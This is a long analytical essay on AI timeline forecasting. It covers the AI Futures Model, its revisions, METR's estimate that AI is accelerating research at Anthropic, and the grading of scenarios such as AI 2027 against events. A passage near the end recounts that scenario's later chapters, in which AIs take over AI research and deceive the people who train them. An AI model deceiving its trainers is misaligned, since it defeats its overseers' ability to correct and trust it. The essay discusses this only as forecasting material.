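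METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff might use, and the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

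### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is an attempt to include the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

In the model, capability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with ten times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit ten times as productive, effective compute rises a hundredfold.

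In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model adds the AI's work to the human engineers' work to get total coding labour. The Automated Coder milestone comes when the AIs alone would be worth more than the engineers alone.

Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. How much it learns from each one depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland's central estimate is that the best human researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's. Once AI's taste exceeds the staff's, the company learns more from the same number of experiments.

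These discoveries make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more of the research. The loop slows because each discovery is harder to find than the last, and because experiments need chips that faster programmers can't produce. A version from August 2026 adds a third constraint, the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

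The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain numbers to get a range of dates, then adjust the result using their judgement. For example, with Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead cut this to 60%, partly to allow for things nobody had thought of. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and assumes that the supply of training data improves in step with algorithms.

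### titotal's critique of the earlier model

*AI 2027* relied on an earlier model, which titotal criticized in detail in a long essay in June 2025. One of the model's curves was superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues later made the same assumption for their accelerating path.

Infinitely many such doublings take a finite amount of time. If the first takes four months, the total is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. titotal objected that such a curve gives early dates almost regardless of what AI can do today. Going from 3.1 hours to a working year would take 25 months. If the best AI could handle only 11-second tasks, a thousandth as long, it would take 35 months, just ten months more. With a constant four-month doubling time, the same difference would add 40 months. titotal also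 argued that the available data could not justify choosing this curve over others, and pointed out errors in the code and a published graph that did not match the model.

Lifland accepted and corrected several of the errors but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that if AI will one day do any project that people can do, however long, its horizon must become infinite, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. This is a good argument that the trend will bend eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

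Just after GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter under tdo's post noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. The best model reached 3.1 hours in spring 2026, so the curve was too early, but only by months.

The dispute changed the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that people disagree strongly about the superexponential curve, that the choice of curve can change the answer enormously, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They looked for other ways to set the model's effective compute requirement for that milestone.

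### Four revisions in twelve months

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The November revision focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). An SAR must also be an Automated Coder, so if an SAR is likely in 2027, an Automated Coder is likely by then too.

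Before December 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding coding milestone was 2030. The new model gave a later date mainly because it assumed a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet do all of the coding. METR's estimate cast doubt on that assumption eleven months later.

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier because three new models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that events were then running at about 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*.

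In August, the forecasters added two measures, the speed-up AI gives software engineers and the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. For Kokotajlo, horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates, which made the forecast seem more reliable.

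That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The choice of inputs can change the forecast by years. Kokotajlo estimated the present speed-up at 2 times, while a METR study that probably erred low found 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. If the gain doubles every five months, a present speed-up of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and a speed-up of 4 puts it in September 2027.

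Kokotajlo and Lifland differed more in their stated uncertainty than in their medians. Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. The medians alone don't show that Lifland saw a real chance of a very long wait.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

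*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it is much less sure that AI does. The 80% is a guess about the present, and METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

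Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. The report also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own figures offer some support. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and the company thought that figure more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

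### How fast the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose 60% of normal progress comes from better software and 40% from more training compute. To double the overall pace while training compute grows as before, software must improve x times as fast, where 0.4 + 0.6x = 2, so x ≈ 2.7. Software progress needs researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, software progress rises with the square root of their speed, so they must work 2.7² ≈ 7 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

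Kwa (2026) inferred from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged each day that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. By the formula above, an exact doubling would speed up overall progress by only about 25%. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

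In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up through emoji reactions in informal polls. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that even a 7-fold speed-up is hard to believe, because it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. This percentage assumes that making each researcher seven times as fast is worth having 7² = 49 times as many. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, and overall progress only 10–12% faster.

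OpenAI's question is the better one, because people find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than to judge how many times as fast they work. But OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates the total effect of AI. The figure also comes from a different company.

Tadepalli's other candidate is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute but not this. If it grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI. Combining this with the 1.12 from OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4, which is also METR's figure when it includes all companies' models. Some of the credit would still belong to AI, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. But the cause matters a great deal for a forecast, because AI that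 improves itself can keep accelerating, whereas a company can't double its growth in chips every year.

### What a 4% surprise implies

Lifland and colleagues had to decide what to do with a model in which a 1.7-fold acceleration was so unlikely. As with AI's early success in mathematics, one result with a 4% chance does not refute a model, but it lends credibility to a rival that had given it 30%. If someone had trusted the old model at 80% and the rival at 20%, the result would leave the old one at

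0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%.

This treats the acceleration as a fact, when it is an uncertain estimate. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the truth were lower. Under the old model, the chance of such a report is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 12%. Under the rival it is 25%. Trust in the old model then falls only to 66%, and someone who still believed that model would think there was an 80% chance that METR's figure was too high. (All of these inputs except the 4% are invented.)

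Lifland and colleagues refit the model by keeping its structure and its assumptions about the uncertain numbers, and discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. They also made simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
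| Software speed-up gained per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up, extended | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few runs that happened to fit. In most of them, AI's research taste was already as good as a median researcher's by September 2026. When the forecasters also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. Filtering can find the best version of a model but can't correct a wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

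The five rows of the table are also not independent. Most rely on Anthropic's data, METR's estimate or both, so a mistake in either would shift several dates at once. The forecasters' own judgement, that a SAR is likely at some point in 2027, is rightly less precise than most of the rows.

### Evidence against a researcher by 2027

An AI can make human researchers faster without being able to replace them. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. But METR chose the task, and the participants worked alongside the AI.

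A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to choose its own research questions. That takes judgement of a kind that models lacked when METR asked them to design useful tests. Faisal reports that OpenAI has found the same weakness in its own data. The AI Futures Model's forecasts depend on research taste improving quickly, and these results suggest that taste lags behind coding ability. METR's update covers only public models, though, and the companies have stronger unreleased ones.

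Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which had seemed to be falling behind but now has new Gemini models that compete with the best. If AI's help with research already decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should not have caught up. DeepMind may have caught up for other reasons, such as more computing power, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Even a SAR in 2027 would not determine when TED-AI arrives. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that a company can collect only slowly. The 35–65% estimate for TED-AI before 2028 therefore rests partly on the assumption that slow data collection won't hold back those fields too much, which METR did not examine.

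Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This estimate seems more defensible than "likely", given the doubts about METR's figure and AI's weakness at work that needs judgement. But the two views differ much less from each other than either does from the surveys.

### Good updating or overconfidence

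Forecasts should change with new evidence, so revising one is not a fault in itself. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, usually after a new measurement, and publishes its reasons. Others have revised their forecasts just as sharply. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes many experts who lengthened their timelines and then shortened them again within months.

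Nobody should be able to predict the direction of a well-calibrated forecaster's next revision, and large swings should be rare unless they settle the question. If p is the forecast probability of an event, p × (1 − p) measures the remaining uncertainty. On average, the squared changes in a calibrated forecast add up to the fall in this uncertainty, so a forecaster whose squared changes consistently add up to more is revising too much.

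A hypothetical forecaster's probability for a milestone goes from 30% to 20%, then to 40%, 50% and 85%. The squared changes add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.18, but the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.08, from 0.21 to 0.13. The forecaster has moved more than twice as much as that drop would justify on average. One such history could be bad luck, but the same excess over 20 or 30 questions would show overreaction. Too little movement would show underreaction. Mowshowitz thinks many people underreacted, since the companies had been reporting rapid acceleration for months.

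Three earlier dates in a row are weak evidence of slowness, because a calibrated forecaster would produce a run of three in the same direction a quarter of the time. The under-4% result is more worrying because it concerned a quantity less than three months away, where the model should have been most accurate. If METR is right, the stated range was much too narrow. People outside the project missed it as well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to accelerate progress much.

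So the revisions look like reasonable responses to evidence by forecasters whose ranges were too narrow. The forecasters could show that their ranges are wide enough by publishing 80% ranges for things METR will measure within months, such as the acceleration at Anthropic and at a second company, if about 80% of the results then fall inside them. The refitted model's median date for a SAR is February 2027. If none exists by the summer, the forecasters should trust those runs less, and they could decide now by how much.

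## Published scenarios and yearly predictions checked against events

Readers can check a scenario's dated details as the dates pass and estimate whether events are ahead of the story or behind it. They can't give the scenario a Brier score unless it includes probabilities. The AI Futures Project checked *AI 2027* this way in February 2026 and again in August, and both times found AI progressing somewhat more slowly than in the story. Other people have graded older scenarios and yearly lists of predictions, and their verdicts depend a good deal on the grader and the grading rule.

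### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo recommend writing a detailed account of how you expect the future to go, waiting, checking how fast events are moving compared with the account, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of your forecast to match. The comparison gives a pace multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long as in the account.

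The authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Assuming straight-line progress, that is (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 19% of the predicted gain, or a pace of about 0.2. Their revenue prediction was much closer: they expected the leading company to have revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion, a pace slightly above 1.

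Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 such quantities. When they averaged within categories and then across them, they got between 0.58 and 0.66, which they summarise as about 0.65. Without grouping by category, they got a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If those seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the average of all 15 would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73, but the average of the five categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average the categories because they are less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies will have. This reason is sensible, and the method also makes their predictions look less accurate.

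### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 extends these intervals to 32 and 51 months.

| Pace | Basis | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The story as published | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
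| 0.65 | February grading, by category | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | February grading, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.8 | Middle of the range in the August grading | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 0.84 | February grading, median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average changes the projected date of superintelligence by almost a year. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same pace as the beginning, which Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted. In February, they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years. After allowing for this slowdown, they put the whole sequence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

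A pace below 1 should not have surprised the writers, because the story followed their modal year for AGI and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. Counting from the middle of each year, AGI was 27 months away in the story and 39 months away by that median, which implies a pace of about 0.7. The February result of 0.65 was close to that, so it would be wrong to read it as a forecast that missed by a third.

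### Which items were slow

The scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation only in October. Valuations therefore rose at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the scenario's pace, depending on the exact dates used.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up research also scored badly, mostly because its starting estimate was too high. It was published before a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks with AI tools than without. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the start.

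For example, suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in nine months, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The gain is 0.2, as predicted, but the pace is scored as 0.25 because 1.25 is only a quarter of the way from 1.2 to 1.4. The AI Futures Project has suggested that its own grade on this item is arguably too harsh for this reason.

Nine months later, AI-driven acceleration may have gone from a slow item to one of the fastest. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate for Anthropic that it is five months ahead of the scenario. In November 2026, 19 months after the scenario's publication, that lead would mean 24 months of predicted progress in 19 months, or about 1.3 times the predicted pace.

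AI 2027's grade on METR's time horizons depends on which curve counts as its prediction, because the graph it published contained an error. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a corrected run of the model, chosen from those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The first figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025, while the second is a better test of the reasoning behind the model.

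Even the 1.04 looks unlikely to last. The corrected run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach about six hours by then. The run's curve is nearly flat at first and then steepens sharply, so almost any fast trend would have matched its early part.

### The August regrading

In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. If both gradings are taken literally, events moved faster than either figure between February and August. A pace of 0.65 over the first ten months covers 6.5 months of the story, and a pace of 0.8 over 16 months covers 12.8, so about 6.3 months of the story happened in those six months.

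But the two gradings covered different sets of predictions. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been far off, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. It also graded the research speed-up twice, once for AI available to the public and once for AI used inside the companies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the changed list. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two scores hard to compare.

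Their largest error in August was about public attention. The survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI, although they thought people were talking about it far more. A reader replied that their impression came from the people they meet, and that they should trust the survey more. Another suggestion was to leave the item out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a good argument about timelines, but leaving the item out would also have removed their worst result.

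The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technical ones. Lifland and colleagues thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened. In the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but they saw no sign of this. The predicted technical gap was about right, with Chinese models roughly four months behind the best American ones on one index, compared with six months in the scenario.

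### Outside graders

The first outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was the most favourable. It reported in autumn 2025 that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Events that the scenario placed within five months therefore took six, which is about 0.83 times the predicted pace.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is more systematic. Its author, who has no connection with the AI Futures Project, extracted 53 predictions and graded them as follows in April 2026:

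| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker's headline figure, 27 of 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%. Predictions that are on track have not come true yet, and counting only those confirmed or ahead gives 39% of the testable ones. The tracker's author writes that most of the capability predictions are running late, but only four of the 53 are listed as "behind". Unless very few of the 53 concern capability, some of the late ones must be listed as "emerging".

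The grading is not fully independent either, because the author checks it against the AI Futures Project's own grades where possible. AI agents gather the evidence, and the author approves each change.

The tracker's main finding is that risks arrived before the capabilities expected to cause them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human help. The author matches this to Agent-2, an AI in the story's early 2027 chapter, and concludes that it happened about a year early.

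FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same event to a different passage, in the chapter for late 2025, where an earlier AI called Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late. Both passages fit reasonably well, and nobody had decided beforehand which one a real hacking model should be compared with.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines research behind *AI 2027*, also draws a looser parallel. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions at the leading company in May 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both cases, with concern for safety treated as disloyalty.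 But the story gave readers in 2025 no reason to expect that the government would try to cut off a leading AI company, because in the story the two work closely together.

FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how accurate a story is, and its own forecast reflects this. It found the parallels unnerving but moved its date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

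Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He explains that he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. The scenario is well regarded, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

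*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Altogether, 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) were fully correct. The grader considered the record impressive, which seems fair because many of the predictions would have seemed unlikely to most people in 2021. The grader also thought the overall pace was about right. The scores are subjective, and the grader changed several of them after showing them to Lifland, who did not check them all.

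Accuracy fell each year, as expected if each chapter builds on the one before. There were only nine predictions for 2022 and 16 for 2024, so chance could also explain much of the fall.

Some of the scenario's predictions were too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. Both would count as failures under Mullins's 30% rule. Kokotajlo and colleagues list the export controls among the scenario's successes because they check only whether the event happened. The wave of AI propaganda that the scenario described did not appear.

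### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the United States and China would race each other.

*How did Leo do?* (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026. The AI model Claude did most of the analysis from web searches, and Google's Gemini criticised the analysis. The clearest miss was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure the graders could find was $60 billion. A reader objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two, with three months still to go.

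The reader was right to wait, because grading the prediction before its deadline meant treating steady growth as if it had stopped. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Whether that makes the prediction correct depends on whether it covers the industry or a single company, since Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion in September.

Another reader built a live scorecard. At the two-year mark, it listed three predictions as on track: the rise in capability, the growth of effective compute, and investment. Two were still open, AGI by 2027 and a government-run AI project. The prediction that freely downloadable models would fade was marked wrong, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models. That grade is in dispute, since developers may have trained the Chinese models partly on the output of American ones, and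 the scorecard's own author wondered whether "wrong" was too strong.

Readers disagreed most about the race with China, the essay's central claim. One saw no evidence of it, pointing out that China had not produced a competitive chip or carried out a known theft of AI secrets. Another replied that Chinese companies were far more competitive than in 2024, though their government was doing little to help them and had discouraged imports of Nvidia chips. Both were looking at the same facts, but Aschenbrenner had not said what level of spending or espionage would count as a race, so this prediction is the hardest in the essay to grade.

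### Eight years of yearly predictions

Since 2018, Benaich's team has ended each yearly review with predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades in the following review. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

The rule for partial credit matters most for the latest batch. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial and three were misses, so the score is 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. One of the partial hits was about opposition to data centres in the United States. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* notes that this opposition did become a campaign issue, but the team had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results. Adding the second claim made the prediction less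 likely to come true, as the conjunction rule implies.

With half credit for partly correct predictions, Benaich's team scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics groups had only four predictions each, but the pattern matches *AI 2027*, which did better on coding than on China.

The misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The team accepts such misses because it believes a forecast must be specific enough to be wrong about timing.

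It is hard to say how good 48% is. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions were about specific and unusual events. 48% would be an excellent record if an informed outsider would have given each prediction a 20% chance, but an ordinary one if the outsider would have given 50%. The team published no probabilities and nobody collected an outsider's estimates at the time, so neither the team's calibration nor its advantage over other people can be measured.

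### Dated statements by company leaders

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions and marked one as a hit. It deliberately collects the loudest claims, so this 20% hit rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general.

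Musk's claim failed clearly, but the other two are harder to settle. Nobody measures what share of the world's code AI writes, and *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that Amodei was "probably wrong" but that the true share could be quite high. Altman's prediction was very similar to one in *AI 2027*, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees". The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own version as fairly accurate, while another grader reached the opposite verdict on Altman's.

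Todd's milder view that company leaders were mostly only a little too optimistic is compatible with the ledger, because a prediction that comes true a few months late misses a strict deadline but is still close to the right date. Scoring by a strict deadline can even favor the worse forecaster. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. Someone who expected a solution around 2054 and gave 2025 a 2% chance would have scored a better 0.0004. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, about nine months after McLau's deadline and 28 years before the other forecaster's date.

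Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be tested. Redwood Research quotes the company's description of such AI, which includes abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

### What a concrete story exposes

Most of these scores come from people grading themselves, or from admirers and critics choosing which claims to grade. *AI 2027* at least published its calculations in a spreadsheet and pointed out some of its own easy hits. For example, it notes that its passage about companies training AI models to follow a written list of rules was already true at publication. Such a passage should earn no credit, but it may still give readers the impression that the story is coming true.

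Loose wording also makes a prediction easier to count as correct. The authors counted their prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models as correct. One reader had taken this to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news, and would have graded the prediction B or B-minus because that has not happened. The authors also didn't say how sure they were of each detail. Missing the predicted score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified was a serious failure of calibration if they were 90% sure of it, but nothing unusual if they were 30% sure.

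The best defence of detailed scenarios is that less specific forecasts are often harder to check. A forecast of only "superhuman coders in 2032" can't be shown to be wrong for years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave critics 15 numbers to check within nine months, along with dozens of descriptions. The scenario stood out to the tracker's author because most earlier AI forecasts were so vague that forecasters could claim success whatever happened. Concrete predictions also made it possible to find the error in the time-horizon graph and the overestimate of the research speed-up, both of which a single date would have hidden.

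This defence works best for a scenario's measurable predictions. A scenario with 15 measurable predictions and 40 flexible descriptions is easier to check than a bare date, but the descriptions tend to make it look more accurate than the measurable predictions do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of their descriptive claims were on pace, while progress on their measurable predictions was at 0.65 of the predicted pace.

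### The later chapters

*AI 2027* describes ordinary progress until the end of 2026. After that, in the scenario, AIs take over AI research, deceive the people who train them and bring two governments close to war. A good score on the early predictions is evidence for these later events only if that score was more likely in a world heading towards them than in one that isn't.

For 2025, it was probably only slightly more likely. Someone who expected AI to level off in 2027 could have made much the same predictions about coding agents, revenue and computing power. Suppose a reader gives the later chapters' account of AI research a 30% chance, and thinks that an early score this good had a 70% chance if the account is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The reader's probability should rise to

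0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

METR's evidence on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is uncertain, but it is more informative because the sceptic and the believer expected different results. The dates for late 2027 depend on whether AI can drive its own progress, and this evidence bears directly on that question.

There is much less evidence about how governments would behave. The story's first major prediction about China has not come true, and FutureSearch thinks the quiet year makes a large Chinese role less likely. Neither grading tests what goals advanced AIs would have. Kokotajlo and colleagues described their project as an "impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. At least one of the scenario's two endings will be wrong, however accurate the earlier chapters are.

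The pace multiplier is therefore a reasonable way to adjust the scenario's dates for automated coding, because the early and late chapters describe the same trend. It is less suited to the events after that, because it is based mostly on benchmark scores, revenue and data centres.

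## How to calibrate a projection for 2027 to 2030

The first Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can arrive only once, so nobody can check a 70% forecast of it by counting how often such events happen. Forecasters have to show their calibration on other questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and readers have to judge how far that record applies to SAR. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Breaking a forecast into explicit steps doesn't remove this problem, but it lets other people see which step they disagree with.

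### What a record on related questions is worth

Questions about AI tend to have linked answers. If a new training method works unusually well, scores in mathematics, programming and hacking may all beat expectations together. Statisticians convert a set of linked questions into the number of unrelated ones that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the forecaster's errors on them, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. With 20 questions and an r of 0.3, the effective number is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. Adding more questions of the same kind would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

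Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for 20 results, and only 12 (60%) fall inside them. If the questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly only about 3% of the time. But if the questions are so correlated that the 20 results are equivalent to only 3 independent ones, the typical deviation due to chance grows from 9 percentage points to 23, so a 20-point shortfall is not unusual. Getting exactly 80% (16 out of 20) would then be equally weak evidence of good calibration.

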